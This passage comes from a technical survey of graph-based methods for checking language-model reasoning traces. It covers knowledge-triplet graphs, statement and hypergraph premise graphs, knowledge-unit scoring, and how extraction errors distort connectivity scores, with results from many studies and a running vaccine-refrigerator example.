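| HotpotQA | 91.9 | 85.0 | 6.9 | 94.9 | 91.9 | 3.0 |
| MuSiQue | 55.3 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 65.9 | 52.5 | 13.4 |

The larger model has the smaller gap on all three sets, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

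More capable models can still make more errors in total. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined 76,537 units of reasoning by coding agents and found that 11.2% contained a false claim. Newer DeepSeek and Qwen models solved more tasks than their predecessors but made 60% and 130% more false claims, respectively. They also wrote longer reasoning and may have tackled harder questions. The Qwen models' error rate rose only from 9.8% to 12.0%, mostly because the kinds of claims they made changed.

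An error matters to premise 4 only if a later step depends on it. Pham and colleagues describe cases where a model made a faulty step but still reached the right answer, either by falling back on a memorised fact or by correcting its mistake later. The final argument lacks support from the text only when the model relied on a memorised fact.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) classified the errors in 24 traces that had reached the correct answer. In eight traces, the errors were in abandoned lines of thought or were corrected before the conclusion. In seven, they were in side remarks, and in another seven, they were calculation errors that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two traces had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer. This is a small sample, but *ReasoningFlow* (2026) also found that models seldom used their erroneous steps as premises for the final answer. The main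 exception was AIME, a mathematics competition, where some models were more likely to rely on an erroneous step than they were on multiple-choice questions.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026), which uses several models to judge each trace, separates fatal defects from others. On AIME problems, one model's traces averaged 0.99 defects, including 0.17 fatal ones, when the answer was correct, and 4.86 defects, including 2.31 fatal ones, when it was wrong. A test that rejects a trace for any error, as Nguyen and colleagues' fact test does, will therefore show a larger gap than one that counts only errors in the argument for the answer.

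The opposite problem also occurs, where every step can be sound but the answer is wrong. Chu and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked which film has the director who was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The model correctly identified both directors and their birth years and concluded that the director of *Moonstruck* was born earlier, but then answered "Please Give".

Chu and colleagues found 145 responses in which every step was sound but the trace as a whole did not address the question or establish the submitted answer. In 69, the trace established the correct answer but the model submitted a different one. In 51, the trace was aimed at the wrong target, and in 25 it was incomplete. Programs that check claims against the evidence caught at most 11.0% of these responses when set to pass at least 95% of reliable traces. A language-model judge that checked only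 whether the trace established the answer caught 42.8%.

### Scores for whole paths

Later systems check a path's structure as well as its content. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) requires each step to be a single triplet and checks it while the model is still writing. A separate model looks first for loops and disconnected steps, then for entities or relations that the documents don't support, then for wrong relations, and finally for a wrong answer. It explains any error it finds and suggests a correction. This raised the average accuracy of five models from 76.7% to 85.6%. Removing loops and disconnected steps from the checker's training lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 points, so structural checks account for some of the gain, but not most of it.

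Kwon and colleagues also extracted triplets from the benchmarks' own supporting passages and looked for a continuous path to the correct answer. They found none for 7.2% of the validation questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, 3.1% in HotpotQA and 14.2% in MuSiQue. Chu and colleagues had people screen samples from the same benchmarks, and the screeners rejected 7.3%, 16.8% and 57.5% of the questions, respectively. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the screeners also rejected ambiguous questions, but the main problem in just over half of the rejected questions was a missing fact or link. This suggests that a path to the correct answer often exists even when the evidence doesn't establish that answer.

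Other systems give a path a numerical score, usually to choose which facts to use in answering a question. *DTKG* (2025) multiplies the scores of the relations in the path:

score(P) = score(r₁) × score(r₂) × … × score(r_k).

One weak relation therefore lowers the score of the whole path, which suits an argument that depends on every step. But the formula also tends to give longer paths lower scores. Four relations that score 0.9 each give 0.66, less than a single relation that scores 0.7. If the longer path includes a necessary step that the shorter one skips, the formula gives the worse argument a higher score.

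GraphWalker's filter uses an average instead. A language model rates each generated question for the completeness of its path, the path's relevance to the question, and the question's coherence. Xu and colleagues discard questions that average below 9 out of 10. A question that scores 10 for relevance and coherence but only 7 for completeness still passes, even though completeness is the rating closest to premise 4.

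A high score may also reflect a chain's plausibility more than its correctness. In the error analysis of *S-Path-RAG* (2026), a system that retrieves paths from a knowledge graph, 28% of errors involved high scores for plausible but incorrect chains.

A language model can write faulty reasoning even when it is given a good path and the correct answer. In *KG-TRACES*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave a model questions, correct answers and potentially useful paths, and had it write out the reasoning. Human checkers found the reasoning logically sound and factually correct in 86% of a sample from one benchmark and 83% of a sample from CWQ.

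### Background knowledge

*Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a trace uses the knowledge a question requires. It uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Four language models listed the facts and principles needed for each question, and a program grouped similar items and kept one from each group. This produced 112,780 *knowledge units* for 14,043 questions, about eight per question.

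A language model then labels each unit as correctly applied, incorrectly applied or not applied. Let K* be the list of units for the question, K̂ the units that the trace applies, and C the number that it applies correctly. Knowledge precision and knowledge recall are

KP = C / |K̂| and KR = C / |K*|.

Suppose that the list for the clinic's question has four units:

- a refrigerator warms up without power;
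- a vaccine spoils above its temperature limit;
- a batch has the same limit as the vaccine it belongs to;
- a refrigerator's temperature affects only what is inside it.

If the labelling model decides that the trace correctly applies only the first two units, precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/4. The low recall is a useful warning, because the missing units concern batch 7's connection to the vaccine and the refrigerator. But the units have no order and no links to particular steps, so the scores can't show where the knowledge was needed. False claims outside the list also don't lower precision, because the model labels only units on the list.

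The scores also depend on the list being right. GPT-4o, with access to web search, judged 94.1% of about 4,000 units to be true. When the researchers reviewed 100 of the units it had marked false, only 33 were wrong, so the true error rate could be as low as 2%. However, a statement can be true in general and wrong for the question. In one of the paper's examples, water drains from a cone, and a unit gives the derivative of the volume with respect to height as (π/3)r². That would be right if the radius stayed fixed, but here it shrinks as the water falls, so the derivative is πr². Using the listed unit would make the final answer three times too large.

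Many of the units also seem helpful but not necessary. The researchers trained one version of Llama 3 8B to prefer correct reasoning that used many units, and another to prefer correct reasoning that used few. Recall was 92.6% for the first version and 74.4% for the second, but they answered nearly the same share of questions correctly (70.1% and 70.6%). If every unit were a prerequisite, such a large difference in recall should have affected accuracy.

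Missing knowledge does explain some errors. Hwang and colleagues took questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly after misapplying at least one unit, and gave the model the units it had missed or misapplied. It then answered 66.2% of them correctly. But some units nearly give away the answer, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasoned better.

One question asks what a common nuclear fission reactor does, and the correct answer is that it heats water. A model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 applied three of the seven units and answered correctly, though the researchers scored only its final explanation and not the longer reasoning before it. Llama 3.1 8B applied all seven correctly, with 100% precision and recall. One of the seven was that reactors don't generate electricity directly, but the model still chose "generates electricity directly".

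*Omanic* (2026) split many questions into simpler ones about single facts and found a similar problem. Even when models answered all the simpler questions correctly, they answered the full question correctly only about 60% of the time when they did not write out their reasoning.

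## What triplets leave out, and graphs of whole statements

Premise 5 is that links between entities make the conclusion follow. In the refrigerator example, the conclusion (T4) needs four triplets and a comparison:

- T2 (refrigerator, warmed to, 14 °C)
- T3 (vaccine, spoils above, 8 °C)
- T5 (batch 7, is a batch of, vaccine)
- T6 (batch 7, was stored in, refrigerator)
- 14 > 8

The conclusion depends on all five of these, but not on T1, the power failure. Without T5, for example, the leaflet might describe a different vaccine.

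In logic, the argument relies on a rule:

batch_of(b, v) ∧ stored_in(b, r) ∧ warmed_to(r, t) ∧ spoils_above(v, m) ∧ t > m → spoiled(b),

where ∧ means "and", and the letters stand for any batch, vaccine, refrigerator, temperature and limit. The four triplets satisfy the first four conditions, but the graph doesn't contain the rule, so it doesn't show that the conclusion needs all five conditions together. Someone could add the comparison as (14 °C, is greater than, 8 °C). However, (4 °C, is greater than, 8 °C) would connect the graph equally well, and only a check of the numbers can tell them apart.

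*VeriCoT* (2025) translates each step into a logical formula. If a formula neither follows from the earlier ones nor contradicts them, a language model proposes the missing premises, and the system keeps those consistent with what the trace has already established. For the refrigerator example, the model could propose T6. That would make the hidden assumption visible, but consistency is a weak test. Nothing in the trace contradicts T6, so it would pass even if it were false because batch 7 had spent the night in a delivery van.

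### What a plain triplet loses

The rule above also ignores time, even though batch 7 has to be in the refrigerator while it is warm. The table shows this and other details that a simple extractor could drop.

| Detail lost | Sentence | Plain triplet |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Batch 7 has not spoiled. | (batch 7, has state, spoiled) |
| Certainty | Batch 7 may have spoiled. | (batch 7, has state, spoiled) |
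| Condition | The vaccine spoils above 8 °C if it stays warm for two hours. | (vaccine, spoils above, 8 °C) |
| Time | Batch 7 was stored in the refrigerator until 01:00. | (batch 7, was stored in, refrigerator) |
| Quantity | The refrigerator was 6 °C above the limit. | (refrigerator, was above, limit) |
| Supposition | Suppose batch 7 was still in the van. | (batch 7, was in, van) |

TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues' extractor keeps words like "may" in the relation, but a program that counts components or looks for paths will not use them.

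Leaving a triplet out doesn't express negation either, because knowledge graphs usually follow the *open-world assumption*, which treats a missing fact as unknown instead of false. In *Three Types of Negation of Triple and its Elements*, Pan (2026) distinguishes several kinds of negation. "x is not positive", "x is negative" and "x is zero" all deny that x is positive, but they have different consequences. Pan proposes a separate symbol for each kind, which can apply to part or all of a triplet. An extractor would then have to decide which kind a sentence expresses, which ordinary prose often leaves unclear.

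Conditions can matter as much as negation. *PropRAG* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a drug that shrank tumors only in patients under 50 with a particular mutation. An extractor might reduce this to (drug, reduced, tumor size), which would suggest that the drug works for everyone. The example is made up, so it doesn't show how often extractors make this mistake.

Suppositions cause a different problem, because a sound argument can contain claims that its author rejects. A model might suppose that batch 7 was still in the van, find that the van's delivery list shows it leaving at noon, and withdraw the supposition. A plain triplet graph would include (batch 7, was in, van) alongside T6, as if the model had asserted both. A test of support would count the false supposition against the trace, although the model used it correctly.

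### Qualifiers, statements as nodes and joint arrows

One fix is to attach extra details, called *qualifiers*, to a triplet. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Its system extracts (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and adds qualifiers for the year and the exclusion. The paper contrasts this with RefChecker's plain triplets, two of which have "France's population of 64.5 million" as their subject. Those triplets keep the details, but their subject is a node that other triplets are unlikely to share.

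Many facts need qualifiers. The system used them for 1,568 of 3,565 facts (44%) in machine-written biographies and for 3,912 of 10,032 (39%) in LongFact, a set of long answers on subjects such as psychology and virology.

The researchers tested whether qualifiers help by checking short claims against supplied evidence. They compared four forms of each claim: plain triplets, triplets with qualifiers, short sentences and the undivided claim.

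| Language model | Plain triplets, F1 | Sentences, F1 | Triplets with qualifiers, F1 | Whole claim, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 81.1 | 83.6 | 85.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 81.5 | 82.5 | 83.5 | 87.6 |

Qualifiers recovered some or most of what plain triplets lost, but leaving the claim whole worked best. One reason is that the system, like GraphEval, rejects a claim if any part of it fails. The format also can't express a condition on a condition, because a qualifier can modify only the main triplet.

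A second repair is to treat a whole statement as a node. The 2026 version of W3C's RDF standard lets one triplet contain another, as in (leaflet, states, (vaccine, spoils above, 8 °C)). Pierre-Antoine Champin, one of the standard's editors, notes that this lets a graph describe a statement without asserting it. This is useful for recording suppositions, since (model, supposed, (batch 7, was in, van)) doesn't imply that the batch was in the van.

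An older technique, *reification*, gives a statement or event its own node and records its parts in separate triplets. In one of Wang's examples, a company sells a subsidiary to another company for $500 million on May 10. Recording the sale requires an invented node, "TransactionX", and five triplets for the three companies, the price and the date. Such structures are hard to search, and they affect connectivity scores because the invented node joins everything involved in the sale into one component.

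The third repair is an arrow with several sources, called a *hyperedge*. It could run from T2, T3, T5, T6 and the comparison to T4, and it would count only if all five were present. This expresses joint premises directly, but finding the right set is hard because a step with n earlier statements has 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of premises, which is more than a million for n = 20.

A graph with such arrows is already a statement graph, because its arrows connect whole claims instead of entities. Several research groups build statement graphs from the text without extracting triplets first.

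### PARC: checking each step against its premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, introduced PARC, which links each step of a mathematical solution to its premises. The premises of step sᵢ are a set Pᵢ of earlier steps for which

F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1, and F(sᵢ | Pᵢ \ {sⱼ}) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ,

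where F is 1 if the given steps are enough to verify sᵢ and 0 otherwise. In other words, the set is sufficient, and removing any member makes it insufficient.

No such set exists for the last sentence of the refrigerator example, because the trace never states T5 or T6. A language model asked for the premises would probably list the second and third sentences anyway. Liu and colleagues use a similar definition for their dependency graphs (see the section on connectivity) and tell their annotating model not to invent missing facts, so their graph would have no node for T5 or T6 either.

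In the first of PARC's two stages, a language model reads the solution up to a given step and lists that step's premises. When the researchers instead asked about each pair of steps separately, the model included too many indirect premises. In the second stage, a language model checks the step by itself for mathematical errors and against its premises for logical errors. If the step passes but one of its premises is wrong, a program labels it an *accumulation error*, meaning that it relies on a mistake.

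For the test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets. The researchers took 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions from each dataset and had GPT-4o create more incorrect ones by inserting errors into correct solutions. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with four of the premise labels and five of the error labels.

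The larger models found most of the premises. Llama 3.1 70B found about 97% of them on every dataset, but 19% to 30% of the steps it listed were not premises. Checking steps against premises instead of the full preceding text improved average accuracy in 27 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The next table shows the percentage of steps that two models labelled correctly in flawed solutions to grade-school word problems.

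| Model and context | Correct steps | Steps with a new error | Steps that inherit an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

The biggest gain was on inherited errors, and it may come more from the program than from the shorter context. In the baseline, the language model chose among all the error types in one request. PARC splits this task into separate questions and uses a program to trace inherited errors through the graph. An experiment that split the questions but kept the full context would show how much each change contributed.

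The method also rejects more correct steps. On fully correct word-problem solutions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 65.4%. Mukherjee and colleagues consider missing premises worse than extra ones, because an extra premise doesn't stop anyone from verifying the step. But if the extra premise is wrong, the program labels a sound step as an inherited error.

Later systems build similar graphs. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses GPT-5 to list each step's premises, and *LCoT-GV* (2026) uses entailment models to find the links.

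### ReasoningFlow: labelling what each step does

PARC has one kind of node and one kind of arrow, which is enough for a short solution where every step is a deduction. The reasoning that newer models write also includes plans, doubts, backtracking and suppositions. *ReasoningFlow* distinguishes these with eight labels for steps: reasoning, planning, fact, restatement, assumption, example, reflection and conclusion. It has another 14 labels for arrows, including "infer", "verify" and "attack".

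If the model supposed that batch 7 was in the van and then refuted this, the graph would show the supposition as an assumption, with an "attack" arrow to the step that refuted it. An evaluator could then judge whether the refutation worked instead of counting the supposition as a false claim.

The guidelines in the first version of *ReasoningFlow* also require an arrow into each step from every earlier step needed to understand its pronouns and symbols, so that a reader can judge the step from those earlier steps alone. "It warmed to 14 °C" would therefore need an arrow from the sentence that mentions the refrigerator.

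Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces containing about 2,100 steps, with two working independently on each trace. Their agreement (Krippendorff's α) was 0.885 for the step labels and 0.919 for the arrows, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The scheme seems clear to the people who designed it, though outsiders might find it harder to apply. The annotators started with the same division into steps, so the figures don't include disagreements about where a step begins.

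Language models then annotated 1,260 traces, which contained 247,700 steps in total. The best models had an F1 of 0.865 for step labels but only 0.646 for arrows when scored against the manual annotations. The researchers also corrected 30 of the automatic annotations by hand, and the original arrows had an F1 of 0.869 against the corrected versions. This score may be higher partly because people who edit an existing annotation tend to leave doubtful arrows alone.

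The labels recover some of what plain triplets lose. The researchers found 161 patterns of proof by contradiction and 2,514 in which a model explored alternatives one at a time. These accounted for 41.9% of all assumptions. Expressions of confidence also tracked correctness. On mathematics and science questions, the steps that reasoning models commented on positively were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for those they were uncertain about and 45.6% for those they doubted.

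The graphs also show that models seldom rely on their erroneous steps. In reasoning models, 79.6% of these steps had no path to the final answer, 6.0% led to a correct answer, and 14.4% led to an incorrect one. The 79.6% figure could be too high, because an error can look unused when the graph is missing an arrow.

### Claim graphs from logic puzzles

Puzzles remove some of this uncertainty because a program can check the claims. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty. In one of them, Tents, the solver places a tent next to each tree, and numbers at the edge of the grid show how many tents belong in each row and column. If a tree has only two free neighbouring squares and one is in a column marked 0, the tent must go in the other.

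Language models extract the claims from a trace and look for the earlier claims that each one follows from. A program then checks most of the claims against the rules and the known solution. If a step depends on something the trace never states, the system adds a placeholder for it. In the clinic's question, a placeholder could mark the missing T6, but only if the language model detected the gap.

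Nothing checks the arrows automatically. When Berdoz and colleagues inspected 200 inferences by hand, 151 were fully correct, and most of the errors were missing premises. The system also draws a separate arrow from each premise to the conclusion, so the graph doesn't record that the premises support the conclusion only together.

The researchers use these graphs to calculate *reasoning-flow efficiency*, η, which is meant to distinguish focused reasoning from wandering. The calculation starts by dividing one unit of "flow" equally among the claims with no incoming arrows. Each claim passes its flow on, split equally among its outgoing arrows. If p(v) is claim v's share of the total flow passing through all claims, then

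H = −Σ p(v) log p(v) and η = (log|V| − H) / (log|V| − log|C*|),

where |V| is the number of claims in the graph and |C*| is the smallest number needed to state the solution. H is an entropy, which is high when the flow is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated in a few claims.

In the refrigerator example, arrows run from the first sentence to the second, and from the second and third to the fourth. The first and third sentences start with half a unit of flow each. The flow through the four sentences is then ½, ½, ½ and 1, or 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% of the total. H is 1.33 (using natural logarithms), and stating the solution takes one claim, so η = (1.386 − 1.332) / 1.386 ≈ 0.04. Adding an unconnected remark about the refrigerator's colour lowers η to 0.03, as intended.

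However, η is 0 for a single chain in which each claim leads only to the next, because every claim carries the same flow and H equals log|V|. This conflicts with Berdoz and colleagues' description of low entropy as a sign that reasoning follows one path. The measure gives higher scores to evidence that converges on a few claims than to a direct route. It also ignores the content of the claims, so the 4 °C variant of the refrigerator example gets the same score as the original.

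The researchers calculated η for 85 solved Tents puzzles from three open models. Two correct solutions to the same puzzle by the same model scored 0.059 and 0.362, so η can differ between solutions that are equally accurate. Its correlation with the share of correct claims was 0.33, which means it explains about 11% of the variation in that share. Its correlation with trace length was close to zero. In a smaller comparison, ten failed attempts averaged 0.055, while 35 correct ones at matching puzzle sizes averaged 0.127. All these results come from one kind of puzzle.

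### Testing sets of premises for entailment

An ordinary statement graph has a separate arrow from each premise to the conclusion, so it can't show whether premises support the conclusion jointly or independently. Suppose the trace also mentioned a label on the vial that changes colour when the vaccine spoils. The label would support the conclusion on its own, whereas the temperature and the limit would support it only together.

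Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, use hyperedges to connect sets of earlier segments to a later segment. A language model decides whether each set entails the later segment, weakly supports it ("implied"), contradicts it or does none of these. A program then checks whether each segment's support can be traced back to the original question and evidence. One supporting set is enough, but every member of that set must also trace back to them.

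The program labels a segment "supported" if this search succeeds, "unsupported" if possible premises exist but their own support fails, and "orphan" if the segment has no usable premises. These labels describe how the segments of the trace support one another, not whether their claims are true, so a false early claim can support everything after it.

The system considers sets of only one or two segments, so if the refrigerator trace stated T2, T3, T5 and T6 in separate sentences, no set could contain all four. The conclusion of the original trace might still count as supported without T6. The second and third sentences make it plausible that batch 7 has spoiled, so the language model could reasonably label them "implied", and the program accepts weak support from nearby segments.

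The researchers tested the method on 100 solutions to difficult mathematics problems and on 40 real cases in children's urology, where two physicians labelled 305 segments of reasoning. They compared it with asking a language model directly whether each segment was sound. The table shows the results for the medical cases, with balanced accuracy calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Direct: sound accepted, % | Direct: unsound rejected, % | Direct: balanced accuracy, % | Hypergraph: sound accepted, % | Hypergraph: unsound rejected, % | Hypergraph: balanced accuracy, % |
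|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.0 | 20.7 | 57.9 | 52.5 | 64.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.5 | 10.3 | 53.9 | 56.3 | 58.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 98.8 | 22.8 | 60.8 | 51.9 | 60.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.6 | 4.1 | 49.9 | 59.4 | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0 | 40.7 | 65.4 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81.9 | 43.4 | 62.7 | – | – | – |

Kohli and colleagues conclude that the hypergraph is more reliable than direct judgement. They use the harmonic mean of the share of sound segments accepted and the share of unsound segments rejected, which is very low when either share is low. Qwen3-30B's score improves from 0.079 to 0.549, but accepting half the segments at random would score 0.5. Balanced accuracy, the ordinary average of the two shares, improves much less, and for Gemma 4 it falls. The main change is that the hypergraph rejects far more segments, including over 40%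 of the sound ones. That could still be useful in a clinic, where accepting nearly everything is dangerous, but the results are only modest evidence that the method can tell sound reasoning from unsound.

On the mathematics problems, the harmonic mean rose for two of the four open models and fell for the other two. The best hypergraph result was 0.676, while DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 0.724 by judging the steps directly.

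In mathematics, orphans and unsupported segments were about equally common. In medicine, 38% to 46% of segments were orphans and only 6% to 10% were unsupported, so the models more often introduced plausible claims without connecting them to anything earlier.

### The two kinds of graph compared

| | Triplet graph | Statement graph |
|---|---|---|
| Can detect | Unsupported facts; missing links between entities; facts missing from a reference graph | Steps without stated premises; inherited errors; withdrawn suppositions, if steps have labels; joint premises, if arrows can have several sources |
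| Needs | Extraction and entity merging; evidence or a reference graph for some tests | Division into steps; a judgement about what each step depends on; a check that the premises are sufficient |
| Fails when | The argument relies on a comparison, a condition or joint premises; a hub creates a false link | The annotator misses a premise or accepts an unstated one; the checker misjudges the inference |

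Graphs of whole statements can represent an argument more fully than triplets can, but drawing the arrows between statements requires much of the judgement that the graph is supposed to test. Extracting triplets also requires judgement, though mostly about what a sentence means and less about whether an inference is valid.

Premise 5 holds for some questions. If Alex Chilton composed "Downs" and died in New Orleans, then the composer of "Downs" died in New Orleans. The conclusion follows from the shared entity because the question asks for exactly this combination of relations. Many factual multi-hop questions have this form, and a path of correct triplets can be a complete argument for them.

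Plain triplets also work well for texts that mostly state facts about named people and places. In the *TriQua* experiments, language-model judges found that over 99% of RefChecker's triplets from biographies preserved the meaning of the source, about the same as for triplets with qualifiers. On the more abstract LongFact answers, the figure fell to 91–93% for RefChecker but stayed at or above 98% for triplets with qualifiers.

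Links between entities help a system find evidence even when it stores whole statements. Wang's system keeps each statement intact but searches for chains of statements that share entities. On HotpotQA, its first five results included 97.0% of the necessary passages.

Triplets are also easier to compare with existing databases. Freebase, DBpedia and Wikidata already store facts in this form, so a program can look up (Alex Chilton, died in, New Orleans) once it has matched the names. The nodes of a statement graph are sentences, so a program would usually have to extract triplets from them first.

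## Errors in automatic extraction and what they do to the scores

All the scores described so far depend on premise 1, that the triplets have the same content as the text. When a program does the extraction, the two rarely match exactly. If the graph of a trace falls into two pieces, the model may have left a gap in its reasoning or the extractor may have made a mistake, and the number of components is the same either way. Other extraction mistakes make a trace with a gap look complete.

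### Kinds of error

The table shows how seven errors affect the refrigerator example. The first four rows start from a complete version of the trace, in which the model also writes that batch 7 belongs to the vaccine and was in the refrigerator. The correct graph for this version, T1 to T6, has one component. The other rows start from the original four sentences, whose correct graph, T1 to T4, has three components. In the last row, the model also writes that batch 7 was in a second refrigerator.

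| Error | What the extractor returns | Components, correct graph | Components, extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed triplet | Nothing for (batch 7, was stored in, refrigerator) | 1 | 2 |
| One entity split into two nodes | (batch 7, was stored in, fridge), but "refrigerator" everywhere else | 1 | 2 |
| Two facts merged into one triplet | (batch 7, was stored in, refrigerator at 14 °C) instead of T2 and T6 | 1 | 2 |
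| Reversed triplet | (refrigerator, was stored in, batch 7) | 1 | 1 |
| Invented triplet | (batch 7, was stored in, refrigerator), which the text never states | 3 | 2 |
| Vague triplets | (refrigerator, had, problem) and (batch 7, had, problem) in addition to T1–T4 | 3 | 2 |
| Two entities fused into one node | "refrigerator" for both refrigerators | 3 | 2 |

Missed triplets, split nodes and merged facts make a sound argument look broken in the graph. Invented triplets, vague triplets and fused nodes hide a gap in an argument, because each creates a path between the power failure and the spoiled batch. The fused node is probably the worst case. It links batch 7 to the power failure, even though the trace undermines the conclusion by placing the batch in a refrigerator that never failed.

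The reversed triplet does not change the number of components, but it raises the reachability score from 0 to 1. The correct graph has no directed path from "power failure" to "spoiled". Reversing the arrow of T6 creates one, even though the resulting triplet is nonsensical.

Connectivity doesn't reveal every missed triplet. If the extractor missed T2, the main piece of evidence, the graph would still be a single component because "14 °C" is a dead node.

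The same errors affect tests of support differently. A missed triplet is never checked, so a false claim can go unnoticed, while an invented triplet counts against a model that never made the claim.

Most of these errors also occur in practice. *Beyond Chunks and Graphs* (Gong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from passages based on Wikipedia. The extractor missed that William I of Hesse was the son of Frederick II. It merged the statement that one James Tuchet succeeded another with the statement that he was the 6th Earl of Castlehaven. It also produced the vague triplet (The Trail, may refer to, various interpretations). From a sentence that mentions only "actress Cate Blanchett", it extracted (Cate Blanchett, is an actress from, Australian). Blanchett is Australian, but that detail seems to have come from the model's training rather than the sentence. An invented triplet is harder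 to notice when it happens to be true.

In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) report an extraction error that reversed cause and effect. Their extractor recorded that misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in Middle Eastern and North African media "exacerbates" legal barriers for transgender people, when the evidence showed that it "results from" them. The correction changed only the relation label and left the arrow running from the misrepresentation to the barriers, so even a measure that accounts for direction would give both versions the same score.

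### How often a sound chain survives

Small extraction error rates compound over a long argument. Suppose an argument is a chain of eight triplets and the extractor recovers each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It then recovers the whole chain with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, so it would leave about a third of sound chains of this length incomplete. If it recovers each triplet with probability 0.90, the probability of recovering the whole chain falls to 0.90⁸ ≈ 0.43.

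Extraction errors are not independent in practice. An unresolved pronoun or a long or badly written sentence can spoil several triplets at once, and a split node affects every triplet that uses the second name. When errors cluster in the same chains, more of the other chains survive. At a 5% error rate, the share of eight-triplet chains that survive must lie between 60%, if no chain has more than one error (1 − 8 × 0.05), and 95%, if the extractor recovers either all eight triplets in a chain or none. At a 10% error rate, the range is 20% to 90%, so the average error rate alone is not enough to estimate how many chains survive.

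Traces also repeat facts, which can give the extractor more than one chance to find a link. For example, a model may mention twice that batch 7 was in the refrigerator.

Gong and colleagues checked the triplets from 50 documents by hand, an average of 11.6 per document. They report that 95.9% of the extracted triplets were correct (precision) and that the extractor found 98.2% of the triplets it should have found (recall). Even so, only 16 of the 50 documents were free of errors.

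The recall figure looks too high. The extractor missed at least one triplet in 26 of the documents. It returned about 580 triplets, of which about 556 were correct, so recall was at most about 95.5%. At that recall, if errors were independent, about 36% of documents would have no errors, which is close to the 32% that Gong and colleagues found. Independence may therefore be a reasonable approximation for short factual passages, though this is a rough calculation from a small sample.

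Most of the errors were of kinds that can break a chain. Missing triplets affected 26 documents, merged facts 20, vague triplets two, and invented triplets one. The check covered only the extraction step, so it doesn't show how often a later merging step would fuse two entities.

### Errors in graphs of club members

*Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses* (Cai and O'Connor, 2025) measures how extraction errors change the shape of a whole graph. It uses social registers, which are books that list prominent people and their clubs. Every triplet has the form (person, member, club). The researchers had correct graphs for 15 registers: Denver in 1931, Rhodesia in 1963, and 13 southern U.S. states in 1951.

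The researchers used four programs to turn the scanned pages into text and seven language models to extract triplets from each version, which gave 28 graphs per register. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3, are now about two years old. Each received one worked example. The researchers also standardised the punctuation and abbreviations in names before comparing the graphs, so simple cleaning didn't fix the errors that remain.

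To find out what went wrong, they sampled 280 incorrect triplets from each of three registers, ten for each combination. The table gives the percentage of each kind of error.

| Error | Result in the graph | Denver | Tennessee | Rhodesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor misspelling within a word | New node | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one wrong word in a name | New node | 6 | 26 | 23 |
| Two entities treated as one | New node | 19 | 0 | 18 |
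| Wrong entity, already in the graph | Redirected link | 4 | 49 | 28 |
| Wrong entity, not in the graph | New node | 4 | 21 | 29 |
| Entirely made-up entity | New node | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Made-up entities were the rarest error overall, although language models are often criticised for making things up. Most of the incorrect triplets created a node that should not have existed (96% in Denver, 51% in Tennessee and 72% in Rhodesia). Even when the model treated two entities as one, it created a new node, because the combined name was not already in the graph. This kind of error doesn't join two existing nodes, whereas fusing the refrigerators did.

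Cai and O'Connor left missed triplets out of the sample because they considered these either random omissions or side effects of the errors in the table.

The extra nodes made many of the graphs too large. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the smallest model, always returned too many nodes. In its worst case, the graph had 122.7% too many nodes and 70.3% too many links. The number of links usually grew less than the number of nodes. With Claude Sonnet, the number of nodes ranged from 5.2% too low to 5.6% too high.

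The next table shows the effect on connectivity. The researchers grouped the graphs by F1 and calculated how far, on average, each measure was from its correct value.

| Measure | F1 0.92 or above | F1 0.84–0.92 | F1 0.76–0.84 | F1 0.40–0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of components | +47% | +72% | +179% | +270% |
| Number of communities (densely linked groups) | +13% | +26% | +72% | +134% |
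| Share of nodes in the largest component | −2% | −4% | −8% | −17% |
| Density (share of possible links present) | −5% | −9% | −17% | −35% |
| Average shortest path in the largest component | +1% | +3% | +4% | +11% |

As extraction accuracy falls, the graphs look more fragmented than they are. In the most accurate group, most measures are nearly unbiased, though Cai and O'Connor report "slightly higher bias" in the numbers of components and communities. They suggest an F1 of about 0.92 as a guideline for reliable analysis.

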